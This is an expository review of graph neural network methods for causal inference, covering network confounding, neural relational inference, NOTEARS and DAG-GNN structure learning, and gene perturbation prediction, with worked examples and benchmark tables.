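Many studies can't randomise treatment. If people tend to copy their friends in getting vaccinated, vaccinated people have more vaccinated friends, and a simple comparison mistakes some of the protection from their friends' vaccines for the effect of their own. Backdoor adjustment then has to cover the traits of friends, of friends' friends and so on, along with the ties between them. Earlier studies typically summarised this information by adjusting for a person's own traits, their number of friends and their friends' average traits. *Graph Neural Networks for Causal Inference Under Network Confounding* (Leung and Loupos, 2022) uses a GNN to learn the summary instead.

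They train GNNs to predict two things from the traits and the network: the probability p that person i has exposure t, and the expected outcome μ under that exposure. The estimate of the average outcome under exposure t is the average over people of

μ(i) + [i has exposure t] × (outcome of i − μ(i)) / p(i)

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The second term corrects the prediction using the people who had the exposure, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to have it. The estimated effect is the difference between the estimates for two exposures.

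The messages in this GNN carry traits, not one person's influence on another, and the final vector describes a person's surroundings for use in adjustment. Leung and Loupos also assume that, given the recorded traits and the network, whatever else affects the treatment is independent of whatever else affects the outcome. An unrecorded love of risk that made people borrow both early and later would violate this assumption, so their method still has Shalizi and Thomas's problem.

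**Layers as an assumption about distance.** Each layer carries information one step further, so using two layers means assuming that people three or more steps away hardly matter for predicting treatment and outcome. Leung and Loupos justify this by assuming that influence fades with distance. In a model where people respond to their friends' average outcome with strength β, the error from ignoring everyone beyond s steps shrinks in proportion to |β|ˢ. They show that if influence fades exponentially, the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the population.

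The test used 5,000 simulations per setting. The true effect was zero, and people influenced one another's treatments and outcomes. People had about five friends each, in networks that linked them either by closeness on a map or at random. The table gives results for 4,000 people. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value, so it should be 95%. The regressions included the conventional controls either linearly or with terms up to the third power.

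| Adjustment | Map: bias | Map: coverage | Random: bias | Random: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN, 1 layer | 0.068 | 93.2% | 0.035 | 92.9% |
| GNN, 2 layers | 0.023 | 94.6% | 0.019 | 93.2% |
| GNN, 3 layers | 0.035 | 93.8% | 0.030 | 91.4% |
| Conventional, linear | 0.156 | 89.1% | 0.137 | 72.4% |
| Conventional, cubic | 0.112 | 91.1% | 0.094 | 83.6% |

Two layers worked best, even on the map network, where two people in a population of 2,000 were about 40 steps apart on average. Reach doesn't fully explain the GNN's advantage, because the one-layer version uses data from the same people as the conventional controls and still had less than half the bias of the linear version. The advantage also depends on having enough data. With 1,000 people on the map network, the three-layer GNN was slightly more biased than the cubic regression.

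Leung and Loupos then applied the method to the spread of microfinance among 4,413 households in 43 Indian villages. The treatment was joining the scheme early, and the outcome was whether a household had joined by a later point in the study. In the network of households that borrow from and lend to each other, the two-layer GNN estimated that having one early-joining neighbour raised the chance of joining by 5.6 percentage points, and having more than one raised it by 20.6. The linear regression gave 5.7 and 19.5, so using the GNN changed the estimates little.

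The number of layers affected the estimates much more when the treatment was having a village leader in the household who had joined early. The estimated effect of having more than one such neighbour was +30 points with one layer, +25 with two and −17 with three. The reported standard errors were about one point, so they don't reflect the uncertainty about how far influence reaches.

### Good predictions and wrong effects

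In *Causal Inference under Networked Interference and Intervention Policy Enhancement*, Ma and Tresp (2020) give the GNN the neighbours' traits and treatments, and also supply the share of treated neighbours directly. To estimate a treatment's effect on an isolated person, they set the neighbourhood inputs to zero. A penalty during training pushes the model towards similar representations of treated and untreated people.

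Ma and Tresp used a dataset of Amazon products to estimate how the treatment, having more than three reviews, affected sales. The true effects are unknown, so they approximated them by matching similar products with few treated neighbours. A standard GNN without the penalty had about half the prediction error of a method based on boosted decision trees (0.312 against 0.615), but about twice the error in the treatment effect (2.400 against 1.222). With the penalty, the best GNN reduced the error in the effect to 1.098.

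In their other two tests, Ma and Tresp randomised the treatment and simulated the outcomes. One used 11,623 members of Pokec, a Slovak social network. The other used questionnaires from 5,578 school pupils. Friendship data were unavailable, so they linked pupils who gave similar answers, and an edge in that graph represents similarity. The best GNN reduced prediction error by 26% on the pupil data and 8% on Pokec compared with the best alternative.

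Ma and Tresp also used each estimator to choose which 30% of the pupils to treat. The boosted-tree method predicted a gain of 0.322 over random choice and achieved 0.002. The best GNN predicted 0.327 and achieved 0.208.

Newer methods relax the assumptions about exposure. *Estimating Treatment Effects in Networks under Unknown Exposure Mappings* (2025) introduces HINet, which doesn't require the researcher to specify the exposure mapping. SpilloverNet, from *Spillover Effects under Network Interference When Neighbours' Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (2026), allows some neighbours to have more influence than others. Both papers test their methods on real networks from the photo site Flickr and the blog directory BlogCatalog, with simulated outcomes. The SpilloverNet tests also simulate the treatment's spread: 10% of people start with it, and in each of three rounds an untreated person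 adopts it with probability 0.3 times the share of their neighbours who have it.

Such tests show whether a method can recover influence that the researchers added along the edges, but they can't show that real friendships on Flickr carry influence. According to *Treatment Effect Estimation with Differentiated Networked Effect on Graph Data* (2026), several GNN studies use the network to capture confounders but still assume that one person's treatment has no effect on another.

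### Recommendations as interventions

Link prediction is the task of predicting which pairs of nodes will become connected, such as a shopper and a product. Ribeiro (2023), in *Link Prediction and Causality*, a Stanford lecture, argues that it is usually a causal task when a website uses it to make recommendations. The site needs to know

P(user i accepts item j | do(show j to i))

A GNN trained on past purchases doesn't estimate how much a recommendation increases sales, because those purchases also depend on what people already wanted and on what the site chose to show them. Suppose a shopper would buy a keyboard with probability 0.30 unprompted and 0.32 after a recommendation, and a football shirt with probability 0.05 unprompted and 0.20 after one. The shopper is more likely to buy the keyboard, but recommending the shirt adds more sales.

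Ribeiro describes two ways a network can form. Links may reflect fixed or independently changing tastes, or existing links may change which new ones form. In the second case, an accepted recommendation affects later ones. Most real networks involve both, and a snapshot of the links isn't enough to tell them apart.

Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which a GNN can still estimate the effect of a recommendation. A user's response must not depend on what happens elsewhere in the network between the recommendation and the response, on the order in which earlier links formed, or on people's identities beyond their place in the network. It must also make no difference whether a link is missing because the site never suggested it or because the user declined it. Under these conditions, pairs in the same structural position respond alike. If two islands have identical friendship networks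 and Alice accepts Carol as a friend on one, her acceptance is evidence about how the corresponding pair on the other would respond. The GNN has to represent the pair jointly, because separate descriptions of the two people can omit how they are connected.

The condition about declined suggestions seems doubtful for a real website, where someone who turned down a product last week probably differs from someone who never saw it. Ribeiro guesses that the condition would be easy to relax. A site could show some items at random, which would remove the confounding from its own past choices. But each accepted item changes the network for the site's next recommendation, so users' responses may still depend on what the site showed to others.

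## Learning the edges from data: masses on springs and proteins in cells

Almost every model described so far was given its graph, for example by experts or from a list of friendships. Often nobody knows the edges, and a network has to infer them from data. Simulated particles joined by invisible springs are about the easiest case, because a spring is both a physical influence and a natural route for messages. Inferring which proteins in a living cell affect which others is much harder.

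### Inferring springs from motion

Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, simulated five or ten particles moving in a two-dimensional box. Each pair was connected by a spring with probability one half, so the arrangement varied between simulations. The network received the particles' positions and velocities over 49 time steps but no information about which pairs had springs, even during training.

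Neural relational inference (NRI) is a variational autoencoder like iVGAE and VACA, but its hidden variables represent edges. Each ordered pair of particles has one hidden variable, whose value is an edge type such as "spring" or "no spring".

Since any pair might have a spring, the encoder passes messages between all of them:

1. A network condenses each particle's trajectory into a vector.
2. Another network combines the two vectors of each pair into a message.
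3. Each particle adds up its incoming messages, and a network turns the sum into a new vector.
4. A final network combines the new vectors of each pair and outputs a probability for each edge type.

If the encoder stopped after step 2, its output for particles A and B could depend only on their two paths. But A and B may move in related ways because both have springs to C, and the encoder can't detect this without C's path.

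The decoder takes the sampled edge types and predicts where the particles go next. It has a separate message network for each edge type, one for pairs labelled "spring" and another for pairs labelled "no spring". It adds up the messages each particle receives, and a further network converts the sum into a change in position and velocity.

A particle moves in nearly a straight line over a single time step, so the decoder could ignore the springs and still predict well. Kipf and colleagues therefore make the decoder predict ten steps in a row from its own forecasts, so that the errors from ignoring the springs accumulate.

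The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method classified correctly. NRI sorts pairs into two types without naming them, so the researchers use whichever assignment of names fits better. Guessing scores about 50%.

| System | Correlation between paths | NRI | Same encoder, trained on the true edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, 5 particles | 52.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Springs, 10 particles | 50.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
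| Charges, 5 particles | 55.8 | 82.1 | 95.0 |
| Charges, 10 particles | 51.4 | 70.8 | 94.6 |

NRI found almost all the springs. When Kipf and colleagues gave the trained model five particles with no springs, it classified 98.4% of the pairs as unconnected.

Charged particles are different because every pair interacts. The causal graph is therefore the same in every simulation, and the edge type, attraction or repulsion, describes the kind of influence. Five particles form ten pairs, which can be labelled in 1,024 ways, but only 16 of these are physically possible because the particles' charges determine the labels. For example, A, B and C can't all attract one another, because at least two of them must have the same charge. The encoder labels each pair separately, so it can output an impossible combination. Nobody could change just one label in a real system, because reversing A's charge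 changes whether A attracts or repels every other particle.

The charged particles are also harder because distant ones barely affect each other, so training does little to correct a wrong label. The next table gives the squared error of forecasts 20 steps ahead for five particles.

| Edges given to the decoder | Springs | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| One type for all pairs | 0.0063 | 0.0092 |
| Inferred by NRI | 0.000021 | 0.0071 |
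| True edges | 0.000007 | 0.0057 |

Inferring the springs cut the error by a factor of about 300, while inferring the signs of the charges cut it by less than a quarter.

### A spring as one edge and as many arrows

A spring pulls on both of its ends, so a causal graph with one node for each particle's motion would contain a cycle. Giving each particle a separate node at each time step removes the cycle, as with the two friends who can infect each other. A spring between particles A and B becomes an arrow from A at time t to B at time t + 1 and another from B at time t to A at time t + 1, and the pair repeats at every later step. The decoder's update is a structural equation in this graph, shared by all particles and all time steps.

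Suppose A is at position 0 and B at position 4 on a line, both at rest, and the spring changes each particle's velocity at each step by 0.1 times the distance between them. In the first step, each gains a velocity of 0.4 towards the other. Without the spring, neither would move. Cutting the spring deletes one undirected edge from the relational graph and the matching arrows, in both directions and at every time step, from the causal graph. If the decoder has learned the law of the spring, deleting the edge lets it predict what happens when someone cuts the spring, whereas deleting the edge between carbon and nitrogen in the hydrogen cyanide example changed only the calculation.

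The two graphs still differ. Holding B in place leaves the arrows from B to A intact, so A still gains 0.4. An undirected edge can't represent this one-way effect, although NRI's separate messages for the two directions can. The graphs also differ because Kipf and colleagues' simulator takes 100 small steps between recorded frames, during which A can move B slightly and B can move C. A therefore has a faint influence on C from one frame to the next, even without a spring between them.

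On real data, the inferred edges may not represent physical interactions. Kipf and colleagues trained NRI on recordings of 31 points on a walking person's body. One learned edge type mostly linked a hand to the other extremities, especially the opposite hand, and the model predicted better with its learned edges than with those of the skeleton. One hand doesn't pull the other, but the walking rhythm probably coordinates both. That would make the rhythm a confounder and explain why the position of one hand helps predict the position of the other.

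The inferred edges also changed with the phase of the stride, although they are held fixed during NRI's training. Dynamic NRI, a later version described in *Roto-translated Local Coordinate Frames For Interacting Dynamical Systems* (2021), lets them change from one time step to the next.

### Granger causality and the hidden particle

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test for causes in time series. One series Granger-causes a second if adding its past improves forecasts of the second made from the past of all the other recorded series. Because an influence can't run backwards in time, the test avoids the ambiguity of the patient records, which fitted arrows in either direction.

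The usual way to apply the test is to fit a new forecasting model to each set of series. In *Amortized Causal Discovery*, Löwe, Madras and colleagues (2020) instead train a single model on many sets that have different causal graphs but the same dynamics. In the spring simulations, for example, the springs connect different particles each time but always follow the same law. After training, the encoder infers the graph of a new recording without further fitting. "Amortized" refers to this reuse of a single training run.

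Löwe and colleagues build on NRI and reserve one edge type, which sends no message, for "no influence". If the decoder can predict B as well without messages from A as with them, then A does not Granger-cause B. An edge from A to B is therefore a claim that A's past helps to predict B.

A hidden particle can make this claim misleading. Suppose something outside the system pushes a particle H left or right at random at every step. A copies H's movement one step later, and B copies it two steps later. A and B are not connected, and the recording leaves out H. A's latest movement then predicts B's next one perfectly, while B's own past does not help predict it, so A Granger-causes B. But holding A still would not change B's movement. If B reacted faster than A, the false arrow would point from B to A.

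NRI would make the same mistake, because a message from A to B improves its forecasts. With real springs, H would also pass some of A's influence on to B, so a false direct edge could reflect both confounding and a real indirect effect. Löwe and colleagues extend their model to infer a hidden influence along with the edges, which improved its results in simulations with hidden confounding, though the researcher must still suspect that something is missing.

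### NOTEARS: writing "no cycles" as an equation

Cells pass signals along chains of proteins that activate or inhibit one another. In 2005, Karen Sachs and colleagues measured 11 proteins and phospholipids (fatty molecules that also carry signals) in individual human immune cells. Each node in the graph is the measured level of one substance. The data cover 7,466 cells, each measured only once, so there is no time series. The dataset became a standard test for causal discovery because it comes with a reference graph of 20 arrows that biologists widely accept.

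The number of possible graphs makes the search difficult. Three variables allow 25 directed graphs without cycles, and 11 variables allow about 3 × 10²². Older methods add or remove one arrow at a time and check for cycles as they go. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced this search with a smooth optimisation problem. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph.)

Their method, NOTEARS, assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. The weights form a matrix W, in which the entry in row i and column j is the weight of the arrow from i to j, and zero means no arrow. NOTEARS looks for the W that gives the smallest squared error when each variable is predicted from its parents, plus a penalty that favours few arrows. The solution must also satisfy

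h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

Here d is the number of variables, W∘W is W with every entry squared, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The exponential of a matrix M is the series I + M + M²/2! + M³/3! + …, where I is the identity matrix. To get the i-th diagonal entry of Mᵏ, multiply the entries of M along each route of k arrows that starts and ends at node i, then add up these products. A graph without cycles has no such routes, so only I contributes to the trace, which equals d. Squaring the weights prevents routes with positive and negative products from cancelling.

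If two variables cause each other, both with weight 1, then M has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, and M² = I. Every even power of M is I, and every odd power is M, which has a zero diagonal. The trace of the exponential is therefore 2 × (1 + 1/2! + 1/4! + …) = 2 cosh 1 ≈ 3.09, so h = 2 cosh 1 − 2 ≈ 1.09. If we remove one of the arrows, then M² = 0, the exponential is I + M, its trace is 2, and h = 0.

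Between these extremes h changes smoothly. Halving the weight of one arrow reduces h to about 0.26, so an optimiser can calculate which changes to W bring the graph closer to having no cycles. NOTEARS adds h to its objective, increases the penalty on it until h is almost zero, and then deletes the arrows with small weights. It can get stuck in a local optimum, but Zheng and colleagues found that it usually came close to the best answer on graphs of ten variables, for which an exact solver could find that answer.

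Later methods use other smooth tests for cycles. *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026) builds on DAGMA, which uses d · log s − log det(sI − W∘W), where s is larger than the absolute value of every eigenvalue of W∘W. With s = 2, this expression equals log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 for the two-variable loop and 0 if one arrow is removed.

These conditions don't determine which way an arrow should point. A single arrow gives h = 0 in either direction, so NOTEARS has to choose the direction by squared error.

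### DAG-GNN: a network whose edges are parameters

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *DAG-GNN*, extended NOTEARS to nonlinear data by turning the weight matrix, which they call A, into part of a GNN. The linear model can be written in two ways:

X = AᵀX + Z, or X = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹Z

The first gives each variable as a weighted sum of its parents plus noise Z. The second computes the variables directly from the noise. Yu and colleagues noticed that the second has the general form of a GNN, with Z as the node features. They built a variational autoencoder from the two forms and added small neural networks f and g:

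Encoder: Z = (I − Aᵀ) f(X)

Decoder: X = g((I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ Z)

In the encoder, each node sends its transformed value along its outgoing arrows, and each recipient subtracts the weighted sum of what arrives from its own transformed value, leaving the part that its parents don't explain. The decoder reverses this with the inverse matrix, which equals I + Aᵀ + (Aᵀ)² + …. The series ends because the graph has no cycles, so the decoder adds up messages along every directed path. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ with weights of 1, the third node receives Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃, and the decoder then applies g to this sum.

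VACA receives its graph as an input, whereas DAG-GNN learns the matrix A during training, along with f and g. NRI also infers edges, but it infers a separate set for each recording. DAG-GNN learns one matrix for the whole dataset because it assumes that all the cells share one causal graph. The functions f and g are the same for every variable, so the weight is the only parameter specific to an arrow.

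Yu and colleagues also replaced the matrix exponential, which some software didn't support, with tr[(I + αA∘A)ᵐ] − m = 0, where m is the number of variables and α is any positive number. On simulated nonlinear data, the share of false arrows among their method's predictions was about a third of NOTEARS's.

The protein data proved much harder. An error in this table is an arrow that one would have to add, delete or reverse to match the reference graph.

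| Method | Predicted arrows | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fast greedy search | 17 | 22 |
| NOTEARS | 16 | 22 |
| DAG-GNN | 18 | 19 |

DAG-GNN found 8 of the 20 reference arrows, reversed another 3 and missed 9. It also added 7 that the reference graph doesn't contain, although 5 of those connect proteins that the reference links indirectly. That makes 19 errors, one fewer than a graph with no arrows would have. NOTEARS made more errors than the empty graph. This count penalizes a reversed arrow as much as a missing one, and the reference graph may itself be incomplete. Still, the gap between these results and the nearly correct graphs that NOTEARS recovered in simulations needs an explanation.

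### Growing variances give away the order

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that variances in typical simulated data tend to grow along the arrows of the causal graph, because each variable adds its own noise to the variation it receives from its causes.

In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ with weights of 1 and independent noise of variance 1 at each node, the variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order. Predicting each variable from those before it gives the arrows. X₂ depends on X₁ with weight 1, and X₃ depends on X₂ with weight 1 and on X₁ with weight 0. But d-separation can't determine the chain's direction, because reversing all the arrows implies the same independencies.

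Squared error favours the true direction for the same reason. The table's total for each direction is the variance of the first variable plus the variance left in each later variable after predicting it from its parent. Standardising rescales every variable to variance 1.

| Direction | Raw data | Standardised data |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ → X₂ → X₃ | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.33 = 1.83 |
| X₃ → X₂ → X₁ | 3 + 0.67 + 0.5 = 4.17 | 1 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1.83 |

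The true direction does clearly better on raw data, but the two directions tie on standardised data. The choice of units can even make the wrong direction do better. If a laboratory recorded X₁ in units a tenth as large, its values would be ten times bigger and its variance would be 100, so sorting by variance would put X₁ last. Researchers can legitimately rely on variances if they know that all the noise terms have the same variance on the scale of the data, but this is hard to check for measurements of different proteins.

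Reisach and colleagues use varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, to measure the problem. It is 1 for the chain and 0.5 when variances carry no information about the order. In simulations set up like those used to test NOTEARS, it averaged more than 0.94. A baseline that only sorted variables by variance and then ran regressions matched NOTEARS and a similar method, GOLEM, on the raw data.

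NOTEARS did far worse on the same data after standardising, and could no longer recover the true graph or even the class of graphs that fit the same independencies. The version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise variances improved after standardising but still didn't recover that class. Methods based on conditional independence tests don't depend on the scale of the data.

On the protein data, varsortability was 0.57, close to chance. Reisach and colleagues found that no method had a consistent advantage on these data, raw or standardised. The protein measurements lack the pattern that helped NOTEARS in simulations, which may explain much of the gap between the simulated and real results.

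Standardising doesn't remove every clue to the edges' direction. In the chain, the correlation is 0.71 between X₁ and X₂ and 0.82 between X₂ and X₃, because later variables get more of their variance from their parents. Reisach and colleagues showed that, in simulated chains, guessing that edges point in the direction of increasing correlation beats chance even after standardising.

### Networks trained to read graphs off data

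NOTEARS and DAG-GNN solve a new optimisation problem for each dataset. Newer methods apply Löwe and colleagues' idea to ordinary tables by training one network on many datasets simulated from known causal graphs. The network learns to predict the graph from the data, and can then do so for new datasets.

*From Observations to Causations* (Rashid and Terejanu, 2025) uses a GNN to classify edges. Its relational graph has one node per variable and an edge between every two variables. Each node starts with 13 statistics of its variable, such as skewness, and each edge starts with 114 statistics of its pair, including correlation, mutual information and the errors of fitted curves. After message passing, the network gives each pair a probability for an arrow in each direction and for no arrow. A final procedure puts the variables in a likely order and keeps only the arrows that agree with it,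 which rules out cycles.

On simulated graphs, the classifier made slightly more errors on average than a neural version of NOTEARS, with 1.40 per variable against 1.36 for one type of graph and 1.66 against 1.33 for another. The next table shows the classifier's results on the protein data, rounded to whole arrows. Rashid and Terejanu use a reference graph with 17 arrows. They took the raw-data figures for DAG-GNN and NOTEARS from the original papers, where DAG-GNN was compared with the 20-arrow graph.

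| Method | Data | Predicted | Correct | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN classifier | Standardised | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| GNN classifier | Raw | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| DAG-GNN | Standardised | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| DAG-GNN | Raw | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| NOTEARS (neural) | Standardised | 42 | 6 | 7 |
| NOTEARS (neural) | Raw | 13 | 7 | 3 |

Standardising cut DAG-GNN's correct arrows from 8 to 1, which fits Reisach and colleagues' objection. The classifier makes about 11 errors on the standardised data and 12 on the raw data, against 17 for an empty graph. Almost every pair of proteins it connects is also connected in the reference graph, but its directions are no better than chance, with 7 of 13 correct on standardised data and 5 of 13 on raw data. Rashid and Terejanu describe the method as robust to scaling, but on raw data it reversed more arrows than it got right. This may be because they trained it on the kind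 of simulations in which variances grow along the arrows.

*CauScale* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to much larger graphs. Its network uses attention, which amounts to message passing between all pairs. One part processes the data table and gradually merges the rows to save time. The other part processes a table of variable pairs, starting from the inverse covariance matrix, and repeatedly takes in information from the first. The network again outputs three probabilities per pair. Peng and colleagues standardise all inputs, so the network can't use the variances directly.

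CauScale was trained on simulations with up to 500 variables, and most of the simulations included data from interventions on single variables. It infers a graph over 1,000 variables in under a second, whereas NOTEARS takes about three hours. The table shows CauScale's accuracy on graphs with 100 variables and 400 arrows. Mean average precision is 100% if the network ranks every true arrow above every false one, and about 4% for a random ranking.

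| Simulated system | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Linear | 99.6% |
| Sigmoid (not in training) | 84.4% |
| Polynomial (not in training) | 50.3% |
| Gene activity, separately trained model | 54.0% |

The best competing method scored 5.6% on the gene simulations. Accuracy therefore depends strongly on how closely a new system resembles the training simulations. Hiding up to 8 of the 100 variables reduced accuracy only slightly, and the score on linear data stayed above 97%. Hiding 64 reduced it substantially.

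Without interventional data, CauScale still scored 98.3% on the linear systems. Dense graphs contain many colliders, which fix the direction of some arrows. The network may also have learned to use the pattern in the correlations, because that pattern survives standardising and the training and test simulations draw their weights and noise from the same distributions. A test on real measurements could show whether its accuracy depends on such patterns. Peng and colleagues leave that to future work, and advise researchers to treat the predicted graphs as hypotheses to check by experiment.

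## Predicting what happens when a gene is switched off

Nobody knows all the causal arrows between genes, so researchers can't use them to work out how switching off one gene affects the rest. Instead, they train models to predict the effects directly, using data from thousands of experiments that switched off a gene. They usually give these models relational graphs, even though the question is causal.

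### Switching genes off and reading out single cells

CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) uses a short guide RNA to steer a blocking protein to one gene, so that the cell makes much less RNA from it. CRISPR activation increases the amount of RNA made from a gene. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers introduce guides for many genes into one pool of cells, then sequence each cell's RNA to identify its guide and measure the activity of thousands of its genes. Cells whose guide targets nothing serve as controls.

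Chance decides which guide a cell gets, just as a coin flip decided who got the bungee voucher. The effect of a knockdown on any other gene is therefore the difference between two averages, and estimating it takes no causal graph. (A knockdown is not quite do(X = x), because it lowers the gene's activity without fixing it at a value.)

A model is needed to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. A set of 102 genes has 5,151 pairs, and the roughly 20,000 human genes have about 200 million. Each type of cell may also respond differently.

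### GEARS and its two graphs

In *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2023) used a GNN to predict the effects of perturbing genes that no one had perturbed before. GEARS learns two vectors for every gene, one for how the gene responds and one for what perturbing it does to the cell. Each set of vectors has its own relational graph, with genes as nodes.

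The co-expression graph covers responses. It links each gene to the genes whose activity correlates most strongly with its own across the training cells, if the correlation exceeds a threshold. The graph for perturbations comes from the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of the processes in which each gene takes part. If N(u) is the set of processes listed for gene u, the similarity of two genes is

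J(u, v) = |N(u) ∩ N(v)| / |N(u) ∪ N(v)|

Two genes with four processes each, three of them shared, score 3/5 = 0.6. Each gene gets edges to its highest-scoring partners.

To predict the effect of a knockdown, GEARS goes through these steps:

1. A GNN on the co-expression graph updates every gene's response vector from its neighbours.
2. A second GNN does the same for the perturbation vectors on the Gene Ontology graph.
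3. The model takes the perturbation vector of the target gene, or the sum of the vectors if there are several targets, passes it through a small network and adds the result to every gene's response vector.
4. A separate output layer for each gene turns its vector into a change in activity, and a second layer corrects this using the changes predicted for the whole cell.
5. The model adds the changes to the measured activity of a randomly chosen control cell.

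Suppose the training data include a knockdown of gene A but not of gene B. Without a graph, training would never adjust B's perturbation vector. If an edge connects the two genes, step 2 mixes A's vector into B's, so the prediction for B resembles what happened when A was knocked down. This works badly for genes with few good neighbours, so GEARS also outputs an uncertainty score.

Neither graph has causal edges. An edge in the co-expression graph may reflect only a shared regulator. An edge in the Gene Ontology graph represents a guess that knocking down either gene would have similar effects, not a claim that one gene affects the other. That guess can be wrong. If gene A activates gene C and gene B represses it, A and B may share many annotations, but knocking down A lowers C while knocking down B raises it. An edge between A and B would then push the predicted effect of knocking down B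 in the wrong direction.

GEARS finishes message passing before the knockdown enters the calculation at step 3, which adds the same vector to every gene, whether or not it is linked to the knocked-down gene. Its messages therefore don't carry the effect of an intervention, unlike those in VACA.

Roohani and colleagues tested GEARS on 1,092 knockdowns in K562 cells, a leukaemia line, and 1,543 in RPE-1 cells, which come from the retina. For held-out genes, its squared error on the 20 genes that changed most was 30–50% lower than the baselines'. On a dataset with 131 pairs of activated genes, the improvement was 53% when the training data contained neither gene of the pair.

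Those baselines were CPA (an earlier neural network), a forecast of no change, and a method that infers a regulatory network and spreads the effect of a knockdown along it linearly. The last is the closest to a causal graph, and GEARS outperformed it. But its network was inferred from expression data, so the result is weak evidence of how a correct causal graph would perform. The single-gene tests also left out another simple forecast, the average effect of the other knockdowns.

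### Adding two effects together

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared GEARS, CPA and five foundation models with very simple formulas. The foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) are large networks pretrained on RNA measurements from millions of cells.

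The first test used a K562 dataset in which Norman and colleagues had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs, and the researchers repeated this with five random splits. Two baselines used no data on pairs at all. With y for the average log activity of all genes, and ∅ for the control cells, they are

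no change: ŷ = y(∅)

additive: ŷ = y(A) + y(B) − y(∅)

Because the values are logarithms, adding changes multiplies the corresponding factors. If activating A doubles a gene's activity and activating B triples it, the additive forecast for activating both is a sixfold increase.

Here is an invented pair with three read-out genes, in base-2 logarithms:

| Read-out gene | Control | A activated | B activated | Additive forecast | Measured for A and B |
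|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The main metric was the L₂ distance, the square root of the summed squared errors. It is √(0.1² + 0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.28 for the additive forecast and √(1.4² + 1.3² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.43 for the forecast of no change. Gene 1 is nearly additive. Gene 2 shows a buffering interaction, since it rose by 1.3 when the single effects add up to a rise of 2.2. Gene 3 shows a synergistic interaction, since it fell by 1.5 when the single effects add up to a fall of 0.6.

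Real interactions are much rarer than in this example. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a read-out gene, about 4%, which makes the additive forecast hard to beat. All seven models had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline on the 1,000 most active genes. The result was the same with the Pearson delta, the correlation between predicted and measured changes, which is unaffected when forecasts are uniformly too large or too small.

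None of the deep models predicted interactions better than the forecast of no change, although they ought to have an advantage over the additive formula, which can't predict any. The test counted a model as predicting an interaction wherever its forecast was far enough from the additive one, so the forecast of no change did so for every gene with a large additive effect. The models rarely predicted synergy, and when they did they were usually wrong. One reason may be that their forecasts barely depended on the perturbation. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same forecast whichever genes had been activated, and the forecasts of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the measurements.

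### Genes that nobody has tested

The additive formula needs a measurement of each gene on its own. For untested genes, which are the reason GEARS has a Gene Ontology graph, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used CRISPRi data from K562 and RPE-1 cells and fitted a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y has one row per read-out gene and one column per knockdown. Each row of G describes a read-out gene with ten numbers, each row of P describes a knockdown with ten numbers, and W is a 10 × 10 matrix that connects them. The vector b contains each gene's average activity over all training knockdowns. G comes from a principal component analysis of the training data, and P reuses the rows of G for the knocked-down genes. The model thus assumes that a gene's response to other knockdowns helps predict the effects of its own knockdown. An even simpler baseline predicts b for every untested knockdown.

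Neither GEARS nor any of the foundation models in this test consistently beat the linear model or the average. The test could not include CPA and scFoundation. When the researchers put the Gene Ontology information from GEARS into P, the linear model did at least as well as GEARS, so the neural network on top of the graph contributed little.

A linear model whose P came from knockdowns in the other cell line consistently beat everything else. Using gene vectors that foundation models had learned from undisturbed cells helped only a little.

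The average does well because many knockdowns have a common effect, such as slowing the cell's growth. *Systema* compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with averages of this kind on ten datasets and found that the averages performed about as well. A model can therefore beat a prediction of no change by learning the shared response, without learning anything specific to the gene that was switched off. This probably explains part of the gains that Roohani and colleagues reported.

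### Better metrics and richer graphs

Predicting the average is safe if the score is a distance, but it doesn't help a biologist choose between two genes, because the prediction is the same for both. Defenders of deep models argue that the metrics should reward distinguishing between knockdowns. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* lists six benchmarks that favoured simple baselines and three more recent ones that found metrics on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". But Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, describe another simple method that outperformed the best deep models.

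Another reply is that the Gene Ontology is too crude a source. TxPert, a 2025 model, runs GNNs over several graphs, including protein associations from the STRING database and similarities derived from large perturbation screens. Wenkel and colleagues, who released it, report better forecasts than earlier methods for untested genes, untested pairs and new cell lines. Most of the edges in these graphs still record similarity or association, but those from perturbation screens are at least based on interventions.

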